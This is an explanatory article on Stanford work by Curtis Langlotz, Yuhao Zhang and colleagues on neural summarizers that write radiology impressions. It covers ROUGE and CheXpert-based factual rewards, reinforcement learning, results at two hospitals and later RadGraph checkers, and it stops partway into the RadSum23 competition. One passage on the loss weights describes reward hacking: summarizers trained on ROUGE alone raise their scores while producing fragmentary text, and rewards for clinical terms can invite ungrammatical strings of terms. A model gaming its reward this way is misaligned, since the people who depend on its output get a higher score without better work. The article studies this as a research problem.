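# Curtis Langlotz and factual correctness in automated summaries of radiology reports

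## Radiology impressions and the 2018 model that writes them

Curtis Langlotz is a radiologist and informatics researcher at Stanford University. He directs the Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) and wrote a book on how to write radiology reports, according to his Stanford HAI profile, *Curtis Langlotz*. He was president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) for the 2023–2024 term, according to an interview with him by Book (2024).

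Langlotz is also the senior author of two papers on having a neural network write the impression, the short summary that closes a radiology report. Yuhao Zhang led both, working with the Stanford language researcher Christopher Manning. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2018) introduced the summarizer, to their knowledge the first of its kind, in *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings*. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019, formally published in 2020), Zhang, Merck and colleagues trained the same summarizer to get more facts right. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (2026), a study from the vendor Rad AI and a cancer center, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues call the 2018 paper "early foundational work" and describe commercial systems for drafting impressions as widely deployed.

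### The report and its readers

A standard report has three parts. The background section gives the type of exam, the reason for it and some of the patient's history. The findings describe in detail what the images show. The impression summarizes the findings for the doctor who ordered the exam. A radiologist usually dictates the findings first, then writes the impression with the patient's condition in mind.

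One report in the 2018 paper concerns a patient with pain and swelling. Its background section mentions three views of the left ankle and no earlier study for comparison. The findings on bone alignment, fractures, joint spaces, joint fluid and soft tissue are all normal. The radiologist's impression is "normal left ankle radiographs".

An error in those four words matters more if the referring physician doesn't read the rest of the report. Zhang and colleagues state that over 50% of referring physicians read only the impression, citing sources from 1988 and 2011. The 2011 source does not seem to support this. It reports a European survey, led by Bosmans, in which 66.8% of clinicians disagreed with the statement "I usually only read the conclusion of a radiology report", according to the *C.O.V.E.R. Study* (Choa and Bosmans, 2018). That study compares the European figure with one from the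 authors' own hospital in the Philippines, where 64.9% disagreed.

Other surveys had broadly similar results, though the figures vary. Mehta, Assimacopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, surveyed 103 clinicians in South Dakota, 15% of whom said they read only the impression more than half of the time. Six of the seven radiologists who answered believed that clinicians do this, which may help explain the higher figure's appeal, though seven is a very small sample. In a French national survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, 17.4% read only the conclusion. The highest recent figure comes from *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, a study at a single hospital, where 43.9% read only the conclusion or skimmed the rest. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Report Best Practices*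 (2016), Langlotz told an audience at the 2016 RSNA meeting that only 38% of clinicians read the entire report, and concluded that the summary needed to be good.

So "over half" is probably too high, though doctors may overstate in surveys how much they read. The argument still holds if the number is lower. In the French survey, 81% said they always read the conclusion, compared with about 38% for the findings, and the largest group (31.8%) used the conclusion to decide how to read the findings. An impression that leaves out a fracture misleads doctors who read nothing else, and gives some of the others no reason to read the findings.

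### Summaries, scores and imitation

Text summarizers are broadly either extractive or abstractive. Extractive summarizers copy whole sentences from the source. LexRank, an extractive method from 2004, links sentences that share words into a network and selects the most central ones. The 2018 study compared its model with LexRank, set to select three sentences. Abstractive summarizers compose new text, so they can write "normal" where the source only lists abnormalities that are absent. Impressions require both copying and composing, because some repeat an observation from the findings nearly word for word and others state a conclusion that the findings don't contain.

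Zhang and colleagues compared systems using ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap between a generated text and a reference, in this case the impression the radiologist had written. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision *P* is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the generated text, and recall *R* is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reference. The ROUGE-L score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), usually multiplied by 100.

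For the ankle report, a standard neural summarizer wrote "normal right ankle". Two of its three words, "normal" and "ankle", match the radiologist's four-word version, giving it a ROUGE-L score of 57. The 2018 model wrote "normal radiographs of the left ankle". Three of its six words count as matches, so it scores 60, only three points more than the summary that names the wrong ankle. The extractive system chose "there is no joint effusion", meaning no excess fluid in the joint, which is true but scores 0.

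The 2018 paper notes that ROUGE measures similarity to the reference and does not sufficiently reflect grammar or usefulness, so a radiologist also compared 100 summaries with the originals in a blind evaluation. Researchers still use ROUGE. For example, *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* reports ROUGE-L for impressions written by GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

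The neural systems in the 2018 paper learned by imitation. In this kind of training, known as teacher forcing, the model receives the findings and the first few words of the radiologist's impression and has to predict the next word. Training adjusts the model to lower the sum

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where *x* is the input and *y*<sub>t</sub> the *t*-th word of the reference summary. Every word counts equally in that sum. Giving "left" too low a probability costs the model exactly what the same mistake on "radiographs" would cost. The 2020 paper adds a second complaint. During training the model always continues a human's text, and in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the 2020 authors hold it responsible for poor output.

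### How the model composes an impression

The first component, the encoder, processes the findings with a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and maintains a running state. One half of the encoder runs forwards through the text and the other runs backwards. For findings of *N* words, the encoder produces *N* vectors, *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>N</sub>, each representing one word in its context. Starting with word representations trained on 4.5 million radiology reports raised the model's ROUGE-L score by about one point.

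A second LSTM, the decoder, writes the impression word by word. Its initial state is *h*<sub>N</sub>, the encoder's last vector. Its state at step *t*, *s*<sub>t</sub>, depends on its previous state and the word it has just written.

If the decoder had nothing else to go on, the whole findings section would have to fit into that one vector, and details would get lost. Attention gets around the problem. At every step the model compares the decoder's state with each word of the findings and computes a score:

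$$e_i^t = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t)$$

The model learns *v* and the two matrices *W* during training. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>, which are positive and add up to 1. The weighted sum of the vectors *h*<sub>i</sub> represents the parts of the findings that matter most for the next word. The model uses this sum and *s*<sub>t</sub> to calculate *P*<sub>vocab</sub>, the probability of each word in its vocabulary.

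The next piece makes the model a pointer-generator, after a 2017 design by Abigail See, Peter Liu and Manning. At each step it can either produce a word from the vocabulary or copy one from the findings, and the attention weights double as the probabilities for copying:

$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,P_{\text{copy}}(w)$$

The model recomputes *p*<sub>gen</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, at each step. *P*<sub>copy</sub>(*w*), the probability of copying the word *w*, is the sum of the attention weights on every occurrence of *w* in the findings. Suppose *p*<sub>gen</sub> is 0.3, the probability of generating "effusion" from the vocabulary is 0.1, and the occurrences of "effusion" in the findings receive half of the attention. Then the word's total probability is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38, of which copying contributes 0.35. The design suits radiology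 because the model can copy a rare term from the findings into the impression even if its vocabulary lacks that term.

Copying from the findings cannot supply the side of the ankle, though, because it isn't given there. "Left" appears only in the background section. The plain pointer-generator received only the findings, which don't contain "right" either, so it must have generated that word from its vocabulary with no information about the side.

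Zhang and colleagues first tried putting the background text in front of the findings and feeding both to the model. The scores fell, presumably, they say, because the model could not keep the two kinds of text sufficiently apart. They then gave the background its own encoder, another bidirectional LSTM. A separate attention step compares each background word with *h*<sub>N</sub>, the last vector from the findings, and combines the background into a single vector *b*. The model computes *b* once per report and feeds it to the decoder at every step, along with the previous state and the previous word.

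The copy formula is unchanged, so the model can still copy words only from the findings. It has to generate "left" from its vocabulary, and although *b* now influences that choice, the architecture doesn't guarantee the correct side. Adding *b* was enough to correct the ankle example. It also helped with a patient who had pain in both shoulders, where the plain pointer-generator reported on only the right shoulder and the full model wrote "unremarkable bilateral shoulders".

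### Data and scores

The data for the 2018 model came from reports of X-ray studies at Stanford Hospital from 2000 to 2014. The dataset excluded reports lacking a usable findings section or impression, covered only the 12 most common body parts, and included at most 10,000 reports for each so that chest X-rays would not dominate. The remaining 87,127 reports were split at random into 60,990 for training, 8,712 for development and 17,425 for testing.

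| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank (extractive) | 30.48 | 17.09 | 28.49 |
| Pointer-generator, findings only | 46.51 | 33.39 | 45.07 |
| Pointer-generator, background prepended | 45.39 | 32.60 | 44.05 |
| Full model, separate background encoder | 48.56 | 35.25 | 47.06 |

The existing pointer-generator design accounted for most of the improvement over extraction, about 16.6 ROUGE-L points. The separate background encoder added another 2.0 points, well outside the margin of error of at most 0.5 points either way. But given how ROUGE-L scores the two ankle examples, a two-point gain could reflect many corrected substantive errors or hardly any.

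The model scored lower on reports from another institution. The authors ran it without further training on 2,691 chest X-ray reports from Indiana University, where its ROUGE-L score was 34.56, compared with 14.60 for LexRank. They described the model as transferring reliably to another organization. "Reliably" seems generous for a score 12.5 points below the one at Stanford, even if the two test sets are not strictly comparable (Indiana's contains only chest X-rays). In one Indiana case, the radiologist recorded stable emphysema and scarring in the lower lungs. The model's impression mentioned stable changes after surgery and no collapsed lung, but left out both the emphysema and the scarring.

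In another test, the authors removed all reports on one body part from the training data and then tested the model on that part. ROUGE-L was 47.49 for knees, 30.38 for chests and 27.83 for abdomens. They suggest that the model could handle knees because it had learned from similar reports on ankles and elbows. Chest and abdomen reports have their own vocabulary. A hospital with few reports on a particular body part could not rely on the model to summarize them.

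### Omissions, inventions and the "about 30%"

ROUGE doesn't identify the kinds of mistakes a model makes, so the authors compared 100 summaries from the development set with their reference summaries. They judged 63 to be good. Of the others, 24 missed critical information, 8 contained something inaccurate or spurious, 4 were redundant, and 6 were ungrammatical. A summary could have more than one fault, so the 37 flawed summaries received 42 labels in total.

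The paper's example of missing information is a report on the lower spine. The radiologist noted a slight backward slip of one vertebra on the next, but the model wrote "no acute bony or articular abnormality". The model also tended to leave out recommendations for follow-up exams. These often do not appear in the findings, so adding them would have required medical knowledge.

The smaller categories are less harmless than their names suggest. The redundant example reads "highly comminuted fracture of the scapular body and likely fracture of the scapular body". It mentions the shoulder blade twice because it puts the comminuted fracture, a break into several pieces, in the wrong bone. The findings place that fracture in the head of the upper arm bone. The ungrammatical example, "calcification acute bony or joint abnormality", is missing the word "no" before "acute".

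According to the 2020 paper, the 2018 study found that about 30% of the model's outputs "contain factual errors or inconsistencies", which made such a system "unusable in practice". The 2018 paper does not give that number. The closest figure comes from adding the 24 summaries with omissions to the 8 with inaccurate or spurious content, which makes 32 out of 100 if no summary had both faults. Without the omissions, the figure is 8%, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

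Counting omissions as errors is defensible, because a doctor who isn't told about a fracture isn't helped by the rest of the impression being true. The fact checker in the 2020 paper also penalizes a summary for leaving out a disease. But omissions outnumber false content three to one, so the "about 30%" figure is nearly four times the rate at which the model made things up.

The two papers also focus on different sources of error. The 2018 paper is concerned with mistakes by radiologists, warning that "crucial findings may be forgotten, which would cause significant miscommunications", and presents automation as a way to help. The 2020 paper is concerned with mistakes by the model, and says factual correctness "is critically important in this domain to prevent medical errors". Neither paper describes a patient who came to harm or estimates how often a wrong impression would change treatment.

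Neither paper uses the word "hallucination", now the usual term for a statement in generated text that its source does not support. The 2018 paper uses "spurious" information, and the 2020 paper uses "spurious facts" and, more often, factual errors. The word appears in a follow-up that Zhang and Langlotz both worked on, *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), in which a model wrote findings directly from X-ray images. That paper attributes "factual hallucinations" to training by imitation and treats incompleteness as a separate problem. In those terms, at most 8 of the 100 summaries from 2018 would count as hallucinated, because of inaccurate or spurious content, and the 24 omissions would count as incompleteness.

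## How the 2020 method checks facts and trains on the result

Zhang and colleagues open their 2020 paper with a chest X-ray report on an 80-year-old man. The findings describe a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse) and, on both sides, pleural effusions (fluid in the same space). The radiologist's impression reads "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue."

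The authors set two other summaries against it. Summary A, "no pneumothorax is observed. bilateral pleural effusions continue", denies the pneumothorax and scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Summary B, "pneumothorax is observed on radiograph. bilateral pleural effusions continue to be seen", is correct and scores 0.44, because its extra words lower its precision. (Applying the ROUGE-L formula to the words as printed gives about 0.80 and 0.63 instead. The gap is narrower, but the wrong summary still comes out ahead.)

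Training a model on ROUGE alone could therefore reward a false statement. The 2020 method adds a second score that compares the clinical facts in the two texts, regardless of wording.

### Turning a summary into facts

The method needs a fact extractor *f*, a program that turns a summary *y* into a list of clinical facts, the fact vector:

$$v = f(y) = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$$

Each *v*<sub>i</sub> records whether one condition, such as pneumonia, is present, and *m* is the number of conditions. If *v* comes from the reference summary and *v̂* from the generated one, the factual accuracy *s* is the share of variables on which they agree:

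$$s(\hat{v}, v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't. Leaving out a disease therefore lowers the score as much as inventing one, which seems right for a summarizer whose errors had mostly been omissions.

For chest X-rays, the extractor is the CheXpert labeler. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues built it to label a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, as described in *CheXpert* (2019), which Langlotz co-authored. The labeler covers 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, "Support Devices" (such as tubes and lines) and "No Finding".

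The labeler first searches the impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then analyzes the grammar of each sentence and applies hand-written rules to mark each mention as negative or uncertain. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The labeler checks for uncertain phrases such as "cannot exclude" before it checks for negations, because a rule for "exclude" would otherwise mark the pneumothorax in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. Finally, it combines the mentions of each observation. One positive mention makes the observation positive, uncertain outranks negative, and an observation with no mentions stays blank. "No Finding" is positive if no abnormality is positive or uncertain.

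The 2020 method reduces these four labels to present and absent, counting uncertain as present and both blank and negative as absent. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist at Stanford reported pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), pleural effusions, and opacities that "may represent infection versus atelectasis" (atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung). Before reinforcement learning, the summarizer named no condition, writing only "no significant interval change", but still received an accuracy of 0.33. That fits three matches out of nine, because neither text mentions an enlarged heart, consolidation or a pneumothorax, and a condition absent from both counts as a match.

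Irvin and colleagues tested the labeler on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labeled by hand, and measured F1 scores of 0.969 for detecting mentions, 0.952 for negation and 0.848 for uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues cite an overall F1 of over 95%, which holds for mentions and negation but not for uncertainty. The labeler also seems less accurate on another hospital's reports. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, tested it on 687 of them and found an F1 of 0.743, against 0.805 for a radiologist, but they averaged differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. In one of the mistakes they describe, the labeler read "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" and labeled the fracture as present. Such a mistake cancels out if both summaries contain the same phrase, but a generated summary that states the same fact in other words can lose points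 even though it is correct.

Zhang and colleagues left some of the 14 observations out of the score. They dropped those that were positive in under 3% of the validation reports, because the F1 scores for these rare conditions varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They also dropped "Support Devices" and "Pleural Other" as ambiguous. This left nine variables for Stanford: no finding, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), airspace opacity, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. For the study's second dataset, from Rhode Island Hospital, they also dropped consolidation, leaving eight. They explain these cuts in terms of the factual F1 used for testing, but the accuracy scores they print, 0.33 for a Stanford summary and 0.75 for one from Rhode Island, fit 3 of 9 and 6 of 8 variables. The reward therefore presumably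 used the same short lists.

### Training on the score

Ordinary training by imitation cannot use factual accuracy directly, because it requires calculating how a slight change in the model's word probabilities would change the score, and a rule-based labeler doesn't allow that calculation. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling summaries from the model and scoring them.

Zhang and colleagues start from the 2018 summarizer, already trained by imitation. For each training report the model writes a summary *ŷ*<sub>s</sub> by sampling, which means drawing every word at random according to its probability. It also writes a greedy summary *ŷ*<sub>g</sub>, taking the most probable word at every step. Both receive a reward *r*. If the sampled summary has the higher reward, training makes it more likely, and if it has the lower reward, less likely. The gradient of the loss is approximately

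$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\big(r(\hat{y}_s) - r(\hat{y}_g)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_s \mid x)$$

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *x* for the input. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient.

The subtraction comes from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Without it, every sample with a reward above zero would get a push upwards, good ones merely a stronger push than bad ones. Subtracting a baseline *b* doesn't change the update on average, as long as *b* does not depend on the sample, because the probabilities of all possible summaries add up to 1:

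$$\sum_{\hat{y}} P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{\hat{y}} P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

It does make individual updates less noisy, and Zhang and colleagues found that it helped stabilize training. Noise can be a serious problem with this kind of reward. In *REVA-PO* (2026), a study of models that write reports from chest X-rays, training on an F1 score from CheXpert labels consistently collapsed early.

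The reward is a single number for the whole summary. A summary's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so the same difference in reward multiplies the term for every word. If a stray "no" reverses a diagnosis, that word gets the same multiplier as the rest. Its effect on the score emerges only over many samples, some with the "no" and some without.

The full loss has three parts:

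$$\mathcal{L} = 0.97\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROUGE}} + 0.97\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fact}} + 0.03\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}$$

*L*<sub>ROUGE</sub> uses ROUGE-L as the reward and keeps the summary short and close to the radiologist's wording. *L*<sub>fact</sub> uses factual accuracy as the reward. *L*<sub>imit</sub> is the imitation loss of the 2018 model, which keeps the text fluent and relevant. The authors tuned the three weights on the development sets. The imitation loss adds up a term for every word of the reference, whereas each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the last weight doesn't mean that imitation supplies 3% of the training signal.

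The 2020 method keeps imitation as part of training because of earlier work on news articles. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found that training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-L score on one dataset but the least readable summaries. Human raters gave them 4.18 out of 10 for readability, compared with 6.76 for imitation alone and 7.04 for the combination. One summary ended in fragments such as "In 11 races." Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises without the improvement it is meant to measure. This can also happen with rewards for facts. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, a later paper with Langlotz as last author, warn that rewarding clinical terms alone would encourage ungrammatical strings of them.

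Zhang and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing a neural network's representations of their words. They found that such metrics, trained mostly on web and news text, worked poorly on radiology reports. Miura and colleagues still included BERTScore in their rewards later that year.

To its authors' knowledge, the 2020 paper was the first attempt to optimize a neural summarizer directly for factual correctness through reinforcement learning. The claim is limited to summarizers. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), which the 2020 paper cites, had already built a reward from the CheXpert labeler for a model that writes findings from X-ray images.

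Even for summarizers, the claim depends on what counts as factual correctness. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used a trained classifier to reward news summaries whose sentences followed logically from the reference summary. This reward discourages contradictions, but apart from a correction for length it doesn't directly penalize omissions, and it uses no list of facts. The 2020 paper's claim is fair if it refers to comparing facts explicitly.

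### The pneumothorax example, worked through

The paper doesn't give accuracy scores for Summaries A and B, but they are easy to work out if we assume the labeler gets all nine Stanford variables right. Summary A is wrong about the pneumothorax and matches the reference on the other eight, including "No Finding", which stays absent because the effusions are still there.

| Summary | ROUGE-L | Factual accuracy | Sum |
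|---|---|---|---|
| A, denies the pneumothorax | 0.77 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 1.66 |
| B, correct but longer | 0.44 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 1.44 |

With equal weights, as in the paper, the wrong summary still scores higher. It loses 0.11 for reversing the diagnosis, while the correct summary loses 0.33 for its extra words. If the greedy output were Summary A and the sample Summary B, training on the combined reward would make the model less likely to produce the correct summary. For the correct summary to score higher, the correctness weight would have to be about three times the ROUGE weight, or about one and a half times if the ROUGE-L scores were recalculated from the printed words.

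The combined reward still favors the true summary when two summaries have similar wording. For example, removing "no" from Summary A raises both of its scores. The reward favors the false summary when the true one needs more words or less familiar ones. The penalty for denying the pneumothorax also doubles if it is the only abnormality, because the denial then makes "No Finding" positive as well. This may partly explain why the method improved factual scores overall despite the example.

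Researchers are still working out how to balance wording and clinical rewards. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that combining them from the start lowered clinical F1, and recommends adding the wording reward only in a second phase. The drop was tiny, from 0.514 to 0.510.

### What the checker misses

The checker compares the generated summary only with the radiologist's impression, not with the findings or the image. In the Stanford report with the edema, the findings mention "unchanged cardiomegaly" but the impression does not, so a summary that included the enlarged heart would lose a ninth of a point despite being faithful to the findings. In the opening example, the findings mention that a lead in the patient's heart may have moved into the inferior vena cava, a large vein. The radiologist's impression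 omits this, so a summary can omit it too and still score 1.00.

Zhang and colleagues state openly that they use the impression as the standard, but they don't list this among their limitations. Their reason was practical: the labeler is designed for impressions, and they found it less accurate on findings. Checking against the findings wouldn't establish what the image shows either. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) examines the discrepancy between labels taken from reports and labels taken from images.

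The authors acknowledge in an appendix that merging "uncertain" with "present" is a simplification. It greatly affects some diagnoses. In the CheXpert collection, 15,658 studies have an uncertain label for pneumonia and only 4,576 have a positive one. The fact check doesn't penalize a summary that turns "may represent infection" into a definite pneumonia. Liu and colleagues had counted an uncertain label as a 50% chance of disease, but their formula doesn't reward appropriate hedging either, because every answer earns half a point when the reference is uncertain.

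All variables carry the same weight, whatever they mean for the patient, and some overlap. Leaving out the phrase about opacities that may be infection or atelectasis changes three variables, so the penalty is three times that for denying a pneumothorax. The authors don't discuss medical importance. They call finer control over individual variables an interesting direction, but their reason is that the gains shifted from one variable to another between training runs. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives rarer observations more weight in its reward, whether or not they are more dangerous.

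A model that seldom reports disease can also score high accuracy, because most conditions are absent from most reports. Zhang and colleagues give this reason for using factual F1 in testing, but they kept accuracy as the reward. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that their model's recall, the share of positive labels it reproduced, was 0.227 with the clinical reward alone and 0.360 with a wording reward alone. They attributed the lower recall to the use of accuracy. Factual F1 rose in the 2020 study, which suggests that its summarizer avoided such a large drop in recall, perhaps because it had the findings to work from.

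A summary can also have the correct labels but describe a condition wrongly. One that puts the pneumothorax on the left instead of the right, or calls a moderate edema mild, would normally get full marks. The paper acknowledges this in part. It focuses on errors that report a present condition as absent, or the reverse, and leaves others, such as wrong adjectives, to future work. It also suggests that a statistical extractor might do better than a rule-based one.

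Fractures and lung lesions are among the labeler's 14 observations but not among the nine in the Stanford score, and recommendations for follow-up are not among the 14. Langlotz and his coauthors justify the cuts by citing unstable F1 scores, but they don't discuss what a summarizer might get wrong about conditions the reward leaves out. The reward that Delbrouck and colleagues designed in 2022 covers body parts and descriptive terms as well as diseases, and keeps "uncertain" as a separate label.

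## What rewarding factual correctness changed, in 2020 and since

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on chest X-ray reports from two hospitals, 130,850 from Stanford and 139,654 from Rhode Island Hospital. The 2018 study had split its reports at random, but in 2020 they split them by date to see whether a model trained on older reports could summarize newer ones. The Stanford training reports run from January 2009 to April 2014, and the 18,827 test reports come from the last four months of 2014. The Rhode Island training reports cover only eight months, and the 29,494 test reports come from the last three months of 2018. This is a fairly easy test of change over time, since no test report is more than eight months newer than the latest training reports.

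The study compares four versions of the same summarizer. The baseline is the 2018 model, which learned by imitation alone. The other three start from the trained baseline and continue training with a reward for ROUGE-L, factual accuracy, or both, while keeping a small imitation loss.

### Why the test uses factual F1

Because accuracy flatters a model that seldom reports disease, the authors tested with an F1 score for each condition, calculated over all test reports:

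$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of reports in which both the generated summary and the radiologist's impression have the condition. *FP* counts the summaries that add it, and *FN* counts the summaries that leave it out. Reports in which both texts lack the condition don't enter the formula. If 3% of reports mention a pneumothorax, a model that never reports one scores 0, even though its accuracy is 97%.

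Factual F1 is the plain average of these scores, over nine variables at Stanford and eight in Rhode Island, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. The labels still come from the CheXpert labeler, which is also used to compute the reward, so the test can miss the same errors as the reward.

### Word overlap brought most of the gain

| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
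|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (baseline) | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Correctness reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

With both rewards, factual F1 rose by 8.6 points at Stanford and 5.5 in Rhode Island. But the ROUGE reward alone, which involves no fact checking, raised it by 7.3 and 4.0 points, which the authors present as their most surprising result. Adding the correctness reward brought only another 1.3 and 1.5 points. The paper's significance tests compare the combined model with the baseline, so this smaller gain could be due to chance, though it appeared at both hospitals.

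The correctness reward seems to work better as a replacement for the ROUGE reward than as an addition to it. Used alone, it gave the highest factual F1 at both hospitals, 2.7 and 2.1 points above the ROUGE reward, and ROUGE-L was still slightly above the baseline. Some advantage is expected because the same labeler was used for both the reward and the test.

One of the paper's examples suggests why a reward for matching words would also improve the facts. The baseline's summary for the Stanford patient with edema, "no significant interval change", shares no words with the radiologist's impression, so its ROUGE-L score is 0, but its factual accuracy is 0.33. ROUGE therefore penalizes an uninformative summary more heavily than the fact checker does. A sampled summary that mentions the edema would usually score higher on both.

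The baseline used this phrase in 34% of its summaries on the Stanford development set, regardless of the findings, while radiologists used it in 17% of theirs. Training with both rewards lowered the model's share to 24%, more than halving the excess over radiologists. Langlotz and his coauthors suspect that imitation encourages generic text that is fluent and relevant but may be wrong.

They also trained a language model on about 222,000 impressions by radiologists and used it to calculate the perplexity of each system's summaries, which is lower for more predictable text. On the Stanford test set, the baseline's summaries were more predictable than the radiologists' own impressions, with a perplexity of 4.8 compared with 6.7. The combined model's summaries scored 6.5.

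Langlotz and his coauthors conclude that even without a reliable fact extractor, training on ROUGE can make summaries substantially more correct. According to an appendix, they always used the average of ROUGE and factual F1 on the development set to decide when to stop training. If that includes the model with only the ROUGE reward, the fact extractor helped to select that model too, which they don't discuss. The effect is probably small compared with a gain of 7.3 points, but a hospital without an extractor could not repeat the procedure exactly.

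### Gains by condition

At Stanford, the combined model improved most on pneumothorax, where F1 rose 13.4 points, from 69.5 to 82.9. F1 also rose 12.5 points for edema, 11.4 for pleural effusion and 10.9 for an enlarged heart. The 0.2-point gain for pneumonia was the only one among the nine variables that was not statistically significant.

The method can improve summaries of pneumonia. In Rhode Island, the score for pneumonia rose 5.7 points, while the score for pneumothorax rose only 3.5, from an already high 89.7. The overall gain was about the same in each training run, but the gains for individual conditions varied. A hospital that trained the model twice could therefore get one version that is better on pneumothorax and another that is better on edema.

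Some scores remained low, including F1 for an enlarged heart, which was 40.4 at Stanford and 33.8 in Rhode Island. This may be partly because radiologists don't always mention an enlarged heart in the impression when it hasn't changed, so its inclusion there is hard to predict.

One Rhode Island report shows the kind of error that the training can remove. The radiologist wrote in the findings that an airspace abnormality in the right lung "is no longer evident". The baseline model copied the description of the abnormality without those words and suggested that it could be pneumonia. The combined model wrote "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", exactly as the radiologist had. Another of the combined model's summaries repeats a word, ending with "atelectasis or aspiration or aspiration".

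### Checking more than a list of diseases

Langlotz's group later developed checkers that cover more of a report. The first two were used to train models that write the findings from chest X-ray images. These models must detect disease themselves, whereas a summarizer receives the findings in words, so the scores below are not comparable with those in the table above.

Miura and colleagues replaced the fixed list of conditions with entities, words for diseases or body parts that a language-processing program recognizes. Their first reward is an F1 score for the overlap between the entities in the generated and reference reports. This covers conditions and locations that the 2020 checker leaves out, but it ignores negation. If the reference report contains "There is no left pleural effusion" and the generated report has a left-sided pleural effusion that has grown, "pleural" and "effusion"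 still match.

Their second reward adds a contradiction check. For each entity, a second model compares the sentence containing it with the most similar sentence in the other report. If the two contradict each other, the match doesn't count. On a test set of 480 pairs of radiology sentences, the second model labeled 77.8% correctly.

With either reward, F1 on five common conditions reached 56.7, compared with 34.6 for the best earlier system. Most of that 22.1-point gain came from the new architecture, which scored 44.7 with imitation alone, and from a reward for BERTScore, the general measure of text similarity that had worked poorly in the 2020 study, which raised F1 to 54.9. Matching entities added the last 1.8 points, so, as in 2020, the reward for facts accounted for less of the improvement than a general reward for similar text. The contradiction check left F1 unchanged but raised precision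 from 46.3 to 50.3 and lowered recall from 73.2 to 65.1, meaning that the model invented fewer conditions and missed more.

The next checker uses RadGraph, a collection of 500 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations between them. A model trained on these reports turns a new report into a network that labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain and links observations to body parts and descriptive words. A reward based on this network can penalize naming the wrong side or severity, errors that the 2020 checker ignores.

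Delbrouck and colleagues tried three versions of this reward in 2022. One compares only the entities and their labels. Another also checks whether each entity has some relation, and the strictest requires the right relation to the right entity. The intermediate version worked best, with an F1 of 62.2 on the same five conditions, compared with 56.7 for the earlier entity rewards. The strictest reached only 51.4. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect it was too strict, because about 80% of the relations generated by the model trained with it counted as wrong, even if they were partly right.

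The separate label for uncertainty also did not teach the model to express uncertainty. On the test set, its recall for uncertain observations was zero. About 30% of the words that were uncertain in the reference came out as definitely present or definitely absent. These observations are rare, so a model can presumably earn a high reward without getting them right.

### Summaries beyond the chest X-ray

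RadSum23, a 2023 competition, returned to summarizing text. Delbrouck, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the RadSum23 Shared Task on Multi-modal and Multi-anatomical Radiology Report*, describe a new dataset of nearly 80,000 pairs of findings and impressions. It covers 11 combinations of scan type and body part, such as CT of the head and MR of the spine. A second dataset contains chest X-ray reports, with a hidden test set of 1,000 from Stanford. Eleven teams made 112 submissions.

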